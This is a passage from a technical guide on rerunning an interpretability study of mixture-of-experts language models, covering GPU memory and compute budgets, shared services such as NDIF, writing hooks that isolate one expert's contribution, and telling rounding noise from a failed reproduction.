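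The right column for a rerun is the one for the precision the original experiment used. 16 bits is the natural choice for the two models in the study, but it may not be for the largest models, because some developers release their weights at 8 or 4 bits. For example, NVIDIA's model catalogue describes OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as designed to fit in 80 GB, whereas its roughly 120 billion weights would take 240 GB at 16 bits.

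The GPU also needs memory for more than the weights. This study needs little extra: saving one output vector per layer takes about 200 kilobytes per prompt, so the 19 GB left over on an 80 GB card is plenty. Shared or general-purpose systems need a wider margin. *eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot of a shared European service for this type of research. The team gave a dense model with 70.6 billion weights five 48 GB GPUs, or 240 GB for about 141 GB of weights. They had to find such allocations by trial and error.

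### Counting the runs

The study's design determines how much computation it needs. Each patch requires its own run of the model, and the layer sweep covered both the discovery and validation cases.

| Stage for Qwen3 | Calculation | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 390 records, clean and noised | up to 780 |
| Layer patches | 128 cases × 48 layers × 2 splits | 12,288 |
| Expert patches, discovery | 128 cases × 8 active experts | 1,024 |
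| Expert patches, validation | 128 cases × (expert 69 + 3 controls) | 512 |
| Total | | about 14,600 |

The filtering figure is an upper limit because records with answers longer than one token fail before the model runs. The table also applies only if the hooks compute each expert's contribution during the clean and noised runs. A script that instead repeats the run with the expert switched off would need up to two more runs per expert patch.

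Each active weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. With prompts of about ten tokens, the total is

$$14{,}600 \times 10 \times 3.3 \times 10^9 \times 2 \approx 10^{15} \text{ operations}$$

An NVIDIA H100, a common data-centre GPU, can perform roughly that many 16-bit operations in one second at its theoretical peak.

Real experiments run far below the peak because, with short prompts, the GPU spends most of its time fetching weights from its own memory or waiting for the Python code. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) reports that activation patching in Llama 3.1 8B, a dense model, took about a third of a second for a batch of 32 prompts on a machine with four H100s. If each single-prompt run of Qwen3 took that long, 14,600 runs would take about 80 minutes. Software that calls the experts one after another could be several times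 slower, but even at one second per run, the runs would finish in about four hours.

Mixtral needs a little over 11,000 runs. The layer sweep accounts for 8,192 of them, and the random pairs of experts for another 1,024. The stricter comparison, restricted to experts active in the clean or noised run, adds only 167. It has two alternative pairs in each of the 61 cases where three experts were active across the two runs, and five in each of the nine cases where four were active.

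The follow-up with looser filters is larger than the original, and its 512 facts require 24,576 layer patches in Qwen3 alone. A reader who accepts the choice of layer 44 and expert 69 can check the main validation figures with only 896 runs: a clean run, a noised run, one layer patch and four expert patches for each of 128 cases.

### When computation starts to matter

A 1,000-token prompt needs 100 times as much arithmetic as a ten-token prompt, plus somewhat more because attention compares each token with all the earlier ones. Running the Qwen3 study on 1,000-token prompts would take a couple of minutes at an H100's peak speed and many hours at realistic speeds.

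Searching for experts in every layer, rather than only in layer 44 as Lu and colleagues did, also takes more compute. Patching every expert that was active in the clean run, across all 48 layers and 256 cases, takes 98,304 runs, or about nine hours at a third of a second each. Testing every pair of active experts within each layer takes 344,064 runs, or about 32 hours. One GPU is still enough if the model fits in its memory.

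Kimi K2.6 needs about ten times as much arithmetic per token as Qwen3, and about 33 times as much memory for its weights at the same precision. In tests of *vLLM-Lens*, a tool for reading and changing hidden states in large models, moving to a larger model increased the number of GPUs more than the running time. The tests ran three lie-detection probes, which are small classifiers trained on hidden states, over 371 samples. Gemma 3 27B took just under two minutes on two H100s, while Kimi K2.5, with 1 trillion weights, took about four and a half minutes on 16 H100s across four machines.

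Those 16 GPUs have 1,280 GB of memory in total, so the Kimi weights can't have been stored at 16 bits. The tool also works only on the hidden state between layers, so patching a single expert would mean extending it. Its developers tried to compare it with a competing tool on several machines, but the other tool ran out of memory even with small models. Getting the software to work at this scale will probably take longer than running the experiment.

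### Renting GPUs

Renting is the simplest way to run the exact checkpoint at its original precision, which keeps the claim being tested the same. Spheron, a company that resells GPU time, lists an 80 GB H100 at $2.98 an hour and an 80 GB A100, an older GPU, at $1.48. Either GPU can hold Qwen3. On the H100, a four-hour run would cost about $12 and the nine-hour search through every layer about $27. Mixtral needs two GPUs, which doubles the hourly price. Spheron bills by the minute after a 20-minute minimum, according to its *VRAM Calculator*. These are one seller's advertised prices, and they change with supply.

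Debugging will probably cost more than the experiment. Running one H100 for a 40-hour week of fixing hooks costs about $119. The 16 H100s that *vLLM-Lens* used for Kimi K2.5 would cost about $1,900 for the same week at Spheron's single-GPU rate, and machines with the fast connections that such a model needs may cost more. It makes sense to write and test the code on a cheaper setup first.

Sellers' tables matching models to GPUs need checking against the memory formula. Spheron's guide pairs Mixtral-8x7B with one 80 GB A100 and Llama 3.1 70B with one 80 GB H100. At 16 bits per parameter, those models need 93 GB and about 140 GB, so the guide's pairings must be for compressed copies.

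University computing clusters are often free to their members but have restrictions. Heithoff and colleagues tried to install their service on a cluster at Friedrich-Alexander University (FAU) with eight AMD GPUs of 192 GB each. The cluster did not allow Docker, the packaging system their software relied on, and it stopped every job after a fixed time. The time limit is a serious problem for a service that must always be available, but much less so for a rerun that finishes in an afternoon. Most of their PyTorch code ran on the AMD hardware with minor changes, and most of these experiments depend on the same software library.

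### Offloading to CPU memory or disk

With offloading, a GPU can run a model that is larger than its memory. The software keeps some weights in the computer's ordinary memory or on disk, and copies them to the GPU when a layer needs them. The checkpoint and its precision stay the same, so the experiment still tests the original claim.

Keeping some of the weights off the GPU makes runs slower. Suppose a 24 GB gaming card holds 20 GB of the Qwen3 weights and fetches the other 41 GB for every run. Copying them from ordinary memory at a realistic 25 GB per second takes about 1.6 seconds per run, so 14,600 runs take between six and seven hours. From a fast disk at 5 GB per second, they take about 33 hours. Both are tolerable for a job that can run unattended.

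Processing prompts in batches saves time because each copy of the weights serves the whole batch. With batches of 32 prompts, the time spent copying from ordinary memory falls from more than six hours to about 13 minutes. However, batching can change the last digits of the results, and the router may be sensitive to these small differences.

Even a trillion-weight model can in principle be run on a server with more than 500 GB of ordinary memory. Copying the 500 GB of 4-bit weights from that memory takes 20 seconds per run. For the full set of prompts, the copying takes more than three days if they are run one by one, but only about two and a half hours in batches of 32.

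Offloading can also break hooks. Some libraries use an empty placeholder for a layer's weights until the layer runs, so code that reads an expert's weights directly may get the placeholder.

### Quantized copies

Quantization compresses a model by rounding its weights to fewer bits. At 4 bits, Qwen3 takes up about 15 GB and fits on the gaming card without offloading. This is the most convenient option on the list but also the most misleading for a reproduction, because rounding the weights produces a different model.

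The rounding changes the hidden states slightly, which can move an expert into or out of the top eight. A fact that only just met the required clean logit difference of 1.0 may also fall below it and be filtered out. The copy would therefore have its own list of usable facts, and possibly its own best layer and expert.

If expert 69 in layer 44 still stood out in a 4-bit copy, that would be evidence that the effect survives rounding, but the original result could still be correct even if it didn't. In 2025, Heithoff and colleagues listed the effect of quantization on causal tracing as an open question they planned to study.

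Names add to the confusion, because papers are likely to use "Kimi K2.6" for both Moonshot's release and the 4-bit copy NVIDIA published in May 2026. When a developer releases a model only at 4 bits, the 4-bit checkpoint is the original.

### A smaller model as a pilot

A researcher can run a pilot on a smaller MoE model to find mistakes in the noise, token positions and bookkeeping before paying for a larger GPU, though the pilot won't test the claim itself. OLMoE is one candidate, since Reblitz-Richardson ran his experiments on it with a laptop. Another is gpt-oss-20b, whose roughly 20 billion weights would take up 40 GB at 16 bits and about 10 GB at 4 bits.

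The pilot can't test claims about expert 69, which exists only in Qwen3. A strong single expert in OLMoE would be a new finding about OLMoE, and finding none would not be surprising, since Mixtral had none either. Some of the code will also need rewriting for the larger model, because the two models may build their expert layers differently.

### NNsight and the National Deep Inference Fabric

The remaining option is to send the experiment to a model that someone else has already loaded. Commercial services accept prompts and return text, but they don't let users read or change hidden states. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built two tools that allow this. NNsight is a Python library for describing experiments on a model's internals, and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a US service that runs them on shared GPUs.

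Researchers suspected that a lack of infrastructure was holding back interpretability research. Among the interpretability papers they surveyed from after February 2023, 60.6 per cent still studied models that scored below 40 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, although much better open models existed. The survey doesn't show how much of this was due to the cost of large models and how much to other reasons for preferring small ones, such as simplicity.

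An NNsight experiment runs in four steps.

1. The researcher writes the experiment as ordinary PyTorch code inside a marked block. NNsight records the operations as a graph instead of running them immediately.
2. The graph's connections to the model are of two types. A getter reads a value from the model, and a setter writes a value back into it.
3. When the block ends, NNsight either runs the graph on the researcher's own machine or, if a single option is switched on, sends it to NDIF.
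4. NDIF inserts the graph's operations into a run of the loaded model and returns only the values that the researcher marked for saving.

In one example, the code sets three neurons in layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B to 10, and the model then completes "The truth is the" with "lie". A graph can't contain a loop, so an experiment can't read a value at layer 44 and write it into layer 10 of the same run. Causal tracing doesn't need to do this, because it takes its values from a separate clean run.

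According to its project page, NDIF splits the weights of very large models across several GPUs, runs the experiment on all the parts and gathers the results. Several researchers can use the same loaded model at once. To keep them from interfering with one another, the server accepts only approved operations and blocks direct access to the weights.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared this arrangement with a dedicated machine, using dense models of up to 66 billion weights. On the dedicated machine, loading time grew almost in proportion to model size, while NDIF users skipped the loading. Sending an experiment over the network added a roughly constant delay, and the remote service was faster overall for models with about 3 billion weights or more. The time saved matters less for a rerun with thousands of patches, because the researcher loads the model once and then uses it for hours.

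NDIF's developers also compared it with Petals, which spreads a model over volunteers' computers. The two performed about equally on ordinary prompts, but NDIF was much faster at activation patching because it changes hidden states on the server, while Petals has to send them to the researcher's machine and back for each change. These are the developers' tests of their own system, and none used an MoE model.

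### Who can use NDIF, and for which models

NDIF runs on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, and uses nodes (individual machines) with H200 and A40 GPUs, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. In June 2026, NDIF's home page listed one node with eight H200s and six nodes with four A40s each. An A40 node has 192 GB of GPU memory, enough for either Qwen3 or Mixtral at 16 bits. The H200 node has about 1,130 GB, enough for Kimi K2.6 at 4 bits but not at 16.

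NDIF's service is free, but only researchers and educators with an affiliation or a collaborator in the United States can use it. *Remote Execution*, part of the documentation for a separate research tool called lmprobe, describes the service simply as US-only. Anyone can install NNsight and use it on their own hardware.

It matters just as much which models NDIF offers. Its *Get Started* page mentions Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 models, and its home page shows gpt-oss-20b. The full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion weights, and gpt-oss-20b are MoE models, but the Llama 3.1 models are dense. Neither of the study's two models is among these examples. The list of available models changes, and the current version is on the service's status page.

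A model that isn't on the list may still be available. In September 2025, NDIF (2025) announced that a future release would let users load any model from Hugging Face, the main public site for model weights, and invited researchers to a pilot. According to its home page, NDIF now offers models on demand, including individual checkpoints. A researcher could ask for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, and should confirm which revision and precision the server has loaded before comparing numbers.

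If the released scripts rely on ordinary PyTorch hooks, running them on NDIF means rewriting their interventions for NNsight. That makes the check a reimplementation rather than a rerun, so when the numbers don't match, it is harder to tell whether the cause is the new code, the hardware or the original result.

### The European pilot

Heithoff and colleagues tested whether a similar service could work in Europe. From May to June 2025, they ran NDIF's software on a server with eight 48 GB GPUs at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences. They chose 16 researchers from seven countries out of 29 applicants. The researchers used the service for activation patching and causal tracing, among other methods.

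The main models were GPT-2 and two dense models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. A partner server at FAU also hosted Llama 4 Maverick, an MoE model, for further tests. Two models could not share a GPU, so some memory always went unused. Models spread over several GPUs sometimes crashed, which is a concern for anyone planning to run a large MoE model this way.

Some users waited up to 30 minutes to download hidden states. Calculating the logit difference on the server can avoid this wait in a causal tracing experiment. For 14,600 runs, the two logits needed take up about 120 kilobytes, whereas the logits for Qwen3's whole vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens would take up roughly 9 GB.

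Sending each of the 14,600 runs as a separate request would mean about 20 times as many requests as the server received on its busiest day, which was just over 700. A script should therefore combine many patches in one request. It should also save results as it goes and retry after an interruption, because users reported frozen models and broken connections.

Users liked the service and asked for additions, including Qwen models. About half estimated that it saved them 10 to 30 per cent of their time, a third estimated 30 to 50 per cent, and one person gave a higher figure. Those shares are consistent with as few as six respondents, and Heithoff and colleagues acknowledge that few participants gave feedback. They planned to keep the server running for selected pilot users and were negotiating for access to H200s at Heilbronn University.

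## Writing hooks that measure the same quantity

Once the model is loaded, the next step is to measure what expert 69 adds to the output of layer 44. Lu and colleagues define this contribution as the layer's output minus its output with the expert switched off and the routing held fixed. The code for this depends on the software library, and a faulty hook can run without errors but measure a different quantity.

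### Packed experts in Transformers

Many researchers load open models with Transformers, a Python library from Hugging Face. Before version 5, each expert in a Qwen3 layer was a separate module, a named part of the model that a hook can attach to. The *Qwen3 MoE training guide* for VeOmni, a training library, includes the older code, which processed the experts one at a time. For each expert, the code selected the tokens the router had sent to it, ran the expert on them, multiplied the results by the router weights and added them to the layer's output.

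A hook on one of those modules received the expert's output before it was multiplied by the router weight, so the script had to apply the weight itself. The hook also received only the tokens routed to that expert. If the router sent the third and seventh tokens of a ten-token prompt to expert 69, the hook got two rows, the last of which belonged to the seventh token. A script that treated the last row as the prompt's final token would record a contribution from expert 69 at a position where it was inactive.

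Version 5 of Transformers has no separate expert modules for most MoE models. Checkpoint files often store each expert separately, but GPUs work faster on a single large array, so the library stacks the experts' weights as it loads them. Hugging Face's *Mixture of Experts (MoEs) in Transformers* (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, where 256 arrays in the file become one in memory.

A Qwen3 expert has three weight matrices and computes

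$$f_j(h) = W^{\text{down}}_j\left(\text{SiLU}(W^{\text{gate}}_j h) \odot W^{\text{up}}_j h\right)$$

SiLU applies a smooth function to each number in a list, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. VeOmni's *Transformers v5 MoE Weight Loading* shows how the new layout combines the gate and up matrices of all the experts in one array and the down matrices in another. With the dimensions in Hugging Face's Qwen3 configuration, the arrays measure 128 × 1,536 × 2,048 and 128 × 2,048 × 768. Together they hold 604 million weights per layer, or 29 billion across 48 layers, which is nearly the whole model.

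A script that tries to access module 69 therefore stops with an error. An experimenter can instead read expert 69's weights from the arrays and repeat the calculation, but this is easy to get wrong. The first 768 of the 1,536 rows belong to the gate matrix and the rest to the up matrix. Swapping the two halves gives wrong numbers without an error, because they have the same shape. The Qwen3-VL files also store these arrays with the last two dimensions swapped, unlike the Qwen3.5 files.

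The Transformers code is still changing, so a release should name the exact version it uses. VeOmni supports only version 5.9.0, while Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists version 5.22.0, which changed how MoE models use memory during training.

### Six ways to run the experts

Transformers also lets users choose an experts backend, the routine that performs the experts' matrix multiplications. Hugging Face's *Experts backends* lists six. All six compute the same weighted sum, but only some produce an individual expert's output as a separate value that Python code can access.

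| Backend | How it runs the experts | Where one expert's output appears |
|---|---|---|
| eager | Loops over the selected experts | In a temporary variable inside the loop |
| batched_mm | Copies the selected experts' weights for every token and multiplies them all at once | In one row for each pair of token and expert, before the weighted sum |
| grouped_mm | Sorts the tokens by expert and multiplies them in one grouped operation | In similar rows, sorted by expert |
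| deepgemm | Sorts the tokens by expert and calls an external GPU program | In similar rows, around the external call |
| sonicmoe | Fuses the sorting, the projections and the activation function into GPU programs | Inside those programs, out of a hook's reach |
| deepgemm_megamoe | Does all this and combines the results across GPUs in a single program | Inside that program, out of a hook's reach |

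An ordinary PyTorch hook attaches to a module, but none of the six backends implements each expert as a separate module. The eager backend is closest to the older code, and Hugging Face describes it as the reference for correctness and debugging. A single command switches a loaded model to it.

nsd9696's *MoE Expert FFN Backend* reports that grouped_mm was about four times as fast as eager on average on Solar-Open 100B, another MoE model. The Qwen3 study takes only a few hours, so most researchers could still use eager despite its slower speed.

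The batched backend is a poor choice for large batches because it copies an expert's weights for every pair of token and expert. Each Qwen3 expert has about 4.7 million weights, or 9.4 MB at 16 bits. A batch of 32 ten-token prompts makes 2,560 pairs, so the copies could take up about 24 GB, but Qwen3 leaves only 19 GB free on an 80 GB card.

When a script generates text with grouped_mm on a GPU, the library switches to batched_mm after the model has processed the prompt. Causal tracing needs only the logits at the end of the prompt, so it never triggers the switch.

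### Changing the router weights instead

A hook can work from outside the backend. In the Qwen3 code from Hugging Face (2025), the router returns its scores, the selected experts and their weights. The layer passes the hidden states, the selection and the weights to a single experts module, which returns the weighted sum of the experts' outputs. A hook on that module's input can change the weights after the router has selected the experts, as fixed routing requires.

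Setting expert 69's routing weight to zero there switches it off and leaves the other seven experts' weights unchanged. Setting the other seven weights to zero instead makes the module return expert 69's contribution directly. The whole measurement takes four steps.

1. In the clean run, a hook saves the three inputs of the experts module in layer 44 at the final position.
2. After the run, the script makes eight copies of the saved hidden state, keeps a different expert's weight in each copy, and calls the module once. The eight outputs are the contributions of the eight active experts.
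3. The script does the same for the noised run and subtracts, which gives the patch vectors. An expert that was active in only one run contributes zero in the other.
4. In each patched run, a hook on the whole MoE layer adds one patch vector at the final position.

The script should call the module after the run finishes, because calling it inside the hook would trigger the hook again. This method needs no extra runs of the full model and should work with any backend that accepts router weights from outside. A call with eight tokens may round slightly differently from the original call with ten.

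According to Hugging Face, when the experts are spread over several GPUs, each GPU holds its own share and the library renumbers them locally. With 128 experts on eight GPUs, expert 69 becomes number 5 on the fifth GPU. A hook that looks for number 69 after the renumbering will find nothing and count the expert as inactive, even if it was active.

### What interpretability libraries offer

TransformerLens gives many models the same named hooks. Up to version 2, it did this by rewriting each architecture in its own code, so any difference from the Hugging Face version could introduce a bug. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) announced a design that wraps the Hugging Face model and leaves its code in place. The new design supports 48 architectures, including Mixtral and Qwen.

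The new design suits a reproduction better. It also keeps the weights as the checkpoint stores them. Older versions folded some weights into others and centred some by default, which can change the internal vectors a hook reads even when the model's predictions stay the same.

TransformerLens' *moe module* lists hooks on an MoE layer's input, output and router scores, but none for single experts. In the *qwen3_moe module*, the expert weights are "single 3D tensors, not a ModuleList". The hooks are enough to patch a whole layer or add a patch vector, but the experimenter has to calculate that vector with the underlying Hugging Face module. TransformerLens version 3 couldn't yet spread a model over several GPUs when it was released in April 2026, and Mixtral needs two 80 GB cards at 16 bits.

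The guide to NNsight, the library behind the NDIF service, lists source tracing, which reaches individual operations inside a module's code. With the eager backend, this could capture an expert's output inside the loop, but the loop runs once for each selected expert, so the script would have to identify which pass belongs to expert 69.

Researchers can also rebuild the separate modules. vLLM's *Adding MoE Support* describes LLM Compressor, a tool that unpacks the stacked weights into one set of modules per expert. This is done for quantization, but hooks can also attach to the unpacked modules. While calibrating a quantized model, the tool sends every token through every expert, then discards the outputs of experts the router did not select for that token. A hook on expert 69 would record those discarded outputs too, so tracing code has to run with that mode switched off.

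### Three ways to remove an expert

Suppose a layer has three experts, to which the router gives probabilities of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25. It keeps the top two and rescales their weights to 0.6 and 0.4. For simplicity, each expert outputs a single number: 2, −1 and 1. The layer's output is

$$0.6 \times 2 + 0.4 \times (-1) = 0.8$$

To find what expert 1 contributed, the experimenter removes it and subtracts the new output from 0.8. The result depends on whether and how the routing changes when the expert is removed.

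| Routing after the removal | Output without expert 1 | Contribution of expert 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed: expert 2 keeps its weight of 0.4 | −0.4 | 1.2 |
| Renormalized: expert 2's weight rises to 1 | −1 | 1.8 |
| Rerouted: expert 3 joins expert 2, with weights of 0.455 and 0.545 | −0.09 | 0.89 |

Fixed routing measures what the expert added to this particular output. Rerouting comes closer to measuring how the model would behave without the expert, which matters to someone who wants to delete experts to save memory. Renormalizing combines the effect of removing expert 1 with the effect of giving expert 2 more weight. Lu and colleagues use fixed routing, so a reimplementation that reroutes or renormalizes tests a different claim.

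The placement of one line of code can change what a hook measures. Setting an expert's weight to zero after the rescaling gives fixed routing. Setting it to zero between the selection and the rescaling gives the renormalized version. Lowering the expert's router score before the selection reroutes the token.

Some software allows only the last of these without deeper changes. vLLM, a program for running models at high speed, has its own Mixtral code, which passes the router's raw scores to a fused experts module. That module selects the experts and rescales the weights internally. A hook on the router can change only the scores, and the resulting weights sum to one whatever the scores are. Under fixed routing, the remaining weight in the example is 0.4, which no choice of scores can produce.

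A script can estimate one expert's contribution by raising that expert's score far above the others. This gives the expert a weight of almost 1, so the layer returns nearly that expert's unweighted output, which the script then multiplies by the expert's original weight. The method needs a separate calculation for every expert, and it works only in models that rescale their weights to sum to 1.

### Other weight rules and shared experts

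If the layer in the example did not rescale its weights, they would stay at 0.45 and 0.30. The layer's output would be 0.6, and expert 1's contribution under fixed routing would be 0.9 instead of 1.2. In Hugging Face Transformers, the norm_topk_prob setting controls this rescaling for Qwen3. It is off by default, but a checkpoint can override the default, so the experimenter should read the value from the loaded model.

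Newer models have more such rules. vLLM's routing code has options for how to turn scores into weights, for a correction that affects which experts the router selects, and for a factor that scales the weights afterwards. Another option, which vLLM's CPU version rejects, applies the router weight to an expert's input instead of its output. With that option, multiplying the expert's output for the unweighted input by the router weight gives the wrong contribution, because halving an expert's input does not generally halve its output.

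Shared experts, which run for every token, also add to the layer's output. If a shared expert added 0.5 in the example, the output would rise to 1.3, but the two routed experts' contributions would still sum to 0.8. The noise also changes a shared expert's input, so its clean and noised contributions differ. An experimenter has to include that difference to reproduce a whole-layer patch.

vLLM's code for Inkling, another MoE model, rescales the weights of the selected and shared experts together, so removing a selected expert and renormalizing would also change the shared experts' weights. This matters only for extending the work to other models, because the Qwen3 and Mixtral checkpoints in the study have no shared experts.

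### Testing a new hook

Four tests catch most of these mistakes, and they need only a handful of prompts.

1. Make a patch that changes nothing. The hook overwrites the layer's output with the values it already has, and the logits should match those of a run without the hook. If they don't, the hook may be writing to the wrong row or changing the number format. A hook that never runs also passes, so the tester should then replace the output with zeros and confirm that the logits change.
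2. Measure an inactive expert. At the final position, 120 of the 128 experts in a Qwen3 layer are inactive, and each should contribute exactly zero. Any other value suggests that the hook has the wrong token or the wrong expert number.
3. Add up the active experts' contributions. Their sum should equal the layer's output, apart from rounding and any shared experts.
4. Patch every expert that was active in either the clean or the noised run. The logits should match those from patching the whole layer.

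The third test also shows which kind of removal the code performs. In the three-expert example, the contributions of experts 1 and 2 sum to the layer's output, 0.8, under fixed routing. With renormalized weights, they are 1.8 and −1.2 and sum to 0.6. With rerouting, they are 0.89 and −0.84 and sum to 0.05. The test on inactive experts can't distinguish these three versions, because removing an expert that the router did not select has no effect in any of them.

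A test needs to be able to fail. vLLM's test for converted experts compares outputs before and after the conversion, but first checks that the outputs are not all zeros, because two layers that both return zeros would agree perfectly.

All four tests can still pass if the code consistently uses the wrong layer or token. An experimenter who counts layers from one when the code counts from zero will get consistent results for the layer after the intended one. When a batch contains prompts of different lengths, the software pads the shorter ones, so the last position may be a padding token. Printing the layer's name and the token at the patched position guards against both errors, and comparing results with a few released rows guards against errors the tests don't cover.

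### Why patching the union must equal patching the layer

The fourth test uses the identity behind the Mixtral reconstruction. Under fixed routing, an expert that is inactive in one run contributes zero there, so the patch vectors of all the experts in the union sum to the layer's clean output minus its noised output. Adding them to the noised output therefore writes the same vector to the same place as patching the whole layer. Every later layer then receives the same input, so the rescue should be equal in every case, not only on average.

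Patching only the experts selected in the clean run may not restore the clean output. Suppose experts 1 and 2 contribute 1.2 and −0.4 in the clean run, for an output of 0.8, while experts 1 and 3 contribute 0.5 and −0.2 in the noised run, for an output of 0.3. Patching experts 1 and 2 produces 0.6, because expert 3 still contributes −0.2. Patching expert 3 as well sets its contribution to zero and brings the output to 0.8.

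Lu and colleagues published Mixtral values of +0.490 for the union and +0.457 for the whole layer, which do not satisfy the identity. The overlap between their confidence intervals doesn't resolve the discrepancy, because the two patches should give the same result for each prompt. Over 128 cases, the difference adds up to about 4.2 logits. The paper does not explain it.

Several things could have caused it:

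- rounding when the code subtracts, sums and adds vectors in a 16-bit format
- separate runs for the two analyses, with different batch sizes, backends or software versions
- different noised baselines, since each rescue is a difference from the noised run
- a removal that renormalizes the weights, or a mistake with experts that were active in only one run
- figures from two versions of the analysis

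The averages can't distinguish between these explanations, but individual results could narrow them down. In 58 of the 128 cases, the noise left the selection unchanged, so the union contains only the two experts from the clean run. If the gap appeared only in the other 70 cases, the code that handles experts entering or leaving the selection would be the first thing to inspect. If it appeared equally in both groups, rounding or a different baseline would be more likely.

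In the paper, the union's rescue exceeds the clean pair's by 0.029 when averaged over cases, but by only 0.002 when each type of fact has equal weight. The excess must therefore be larger in the types of fact with many cases, so a reader with the rows could start with those types.

### Hooks on inference servers

The Transformers library is fast enough for the Qwen3 and Mixtral experiments. Models with a trillion weights usually run on an inference server, a program such as vLLM or SGLang that spreads a model over many GPUs and processes many requests at once. These servers are harder to hook because of the techniques that make them fast.

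Goodfire, an interpretability company, faced this problem when it studied Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter MoE model from Moonshot. It wanted one layer's hidden states for 3 billion tokens to train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks hidden states into parts people can interpret. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how its engineers modified a copy of SGLang to collect these hidden states.

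SGLang joins the tokens of unrelated requests into one list. If three prompts have 9, 12 and 10 tokens, the hook receives 31 rows, and the prompts end at rows 9, 21 and 31. The code in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026), which hooks a dense model in vLLM, saves only the last row. That is correct for one prompt at a time, but with these three it would save only the third prompt's last row.

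The server also cuts long prompts into chunks and processes them in separate passes. Only the last chunk contains the final position, so a hook that patches the end of every chunk would also change tokens in the middle of the prompt. Goodfire's program had to record where each chunk came from and put the pieces back in order.

Kimi K2 Thinking was split across eight GPUs, so a hook on one of them may capture only part of a result. Goodfire avoided this by reading the hidden state after the GPUs had combined their partial results. When patching, if each GPU adds the full patch vector before the results are summed, the total includes the patch eight times. After the sum, each GPU has its own copy of the hidden state, and the patch has to change every copy. *vLLM-Lens* does this by changing the hidden state on every GPU that shares a layer, but it saves a copy from only one.

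The last obstacle is CUDA graphs, which are recorded sequences of GPU operations. The server replays them without returning to the Python code, so Python hooks normally do not run. *Detecting Safety Training Modification* turns the graphs off in vLLM with the `enforce_eager` setting. Goodfire also ran without them, because they mainly speed up generating new tokens and its experiment only processed existing text.

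With these changes, one machine with eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens per second. Ten machines finished the 3 billion tokens in about six hours and produced roughly 33 terabytes of compressed data. At 100 tokens per second, the rate Goodfire gives for a naive approach, the job would have taken about 347 days.

Goodfire's hidden states alone could not show what one expert contributed, because they combine the layer's output with everything that earlier layers added. Patching them would still work. The model adds the MoE layer's output to the hidden state, so adding a vector to the hidden state right after the layer has the same effect as adding it to the layer's output. A server tool that can add a vector at a chosen layer and token can therefore perform the patched runs, if the experimenter has calculated the vector some other way.

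*vLLM-Lens* is one such tool, and several others came out in 2026. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) builds operations for reading and steering hidden states into the CUDA graphs, so the graphs can stay on. It also accepts ordinary PyTorch hooks, but only with the graphs off, and it has no ready-made component for single experts. DMI likewise reads internal values from Transformers and vLLM without disabling CUDA graphs.

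*Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a system that captures hidden states and steers several layers while the model runs across GPUs. *OrigaMI* (2026) describes a server with built-in interpretability functions. One of its examples reads a hidden state at one layer and, depending on the result, changes a later layer in the same run. This requires the server to perform the reads and writes in the right order and at the right layers.

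Using a server for Qwen3 would save little time overall. In the *vLLM-Lens* developers' own test on a dense model with 30 billion weights, their tool was 8.1 times as fast as Transformers with ordinary hooks. The same speedup would cut a four-hour rerun to about half an hour, but writing and testing an expert-level hook for vLLM would probably take longer than the three and a half hours saved. The extra work is harder to avoid for Kimi K2 Thinking, and includes writing code to calculate each expert's contribution inside the server's fused routines.

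## Telling numerical noise from a failed reproduction

A rerun with correct hooks can still differ slightly from the published numbers. When Lu and colleagues replayed the validation cases, expert 69 had a mean rescue of +0.459 instead of +0.463, with one fewer active case. Someone whose rerun gives +0.455, or +0.41, needs to know whether rounding could explain the difference or whether the code is wrong.

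### Why the same prompt gives different numbers

Computers round after every addition, so the order of additions can change a sum. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in bfloat16. Between 1 and 2, this format can store only multiples of 1/128, or about 0.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half a step, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1.0 and then adding 0.0027 gives 1.0, because each addition rounds back down. In 32-bit arithmetic, both orders give the same answer.

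Each entry in a matrix product is a sum of hundreds or thousands of terms. A GPU splits the sum into parts, computes them in parallel and adds the results. The program that does this, called a kernel, determines the order of addition, and the software chooses kernels to suit the job. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) describes an attention kernel that sets the number of parts based on the batch size. Adding other prompts to the batch therefore changes the arithmetic for the prompt under study. *LLM-42* (2026) describes the same effect in matrix multiplication and normalization.

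Changing the GPU can also change the order of additions. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's library picks kernels according to the GPU's architecture, and that the chip's matrix units round differently from one generation to the next. When GPUs share a sum, the number of GPUs matters because two partial totals give the same result in either order, but four can be added in several ways that round differently. Changing the experts backend can also change the result, because each backend groups the multiplications differently.

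Results from a shared server vary mainly because its load, and so its batch size, varies. People often attribute the variation to parallel threads finishing in a random order. But in a September 2025 post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the AI lab Thinking Machines found that a normal run of a language model usually contains no additions whose order depends on which thread finishes first. A rerun on a private machine with the same GPU, software and batches will usually give exactly the same results.

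*DiFR* (2025) describes another cause, which affects MoE models that limit how many tokens each expert accepts. In these models, the other prompts in a batch can affect which experts process a token. The Transformers code for Qwen3 and Mixtral sets no such limit.

Yuan and colleagues measured the combined effect by running four dense models on two types of GPU, with two or four GPUs and three batch sizes. One reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics test had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 set-ups in bfloat16, and zero in 32-bit arithmetic. Causal tracing should vary much less, because a tracing run stops after computing the logits for one token. A reasoning model writes thousands of tokens, and one different token can change everything after it.

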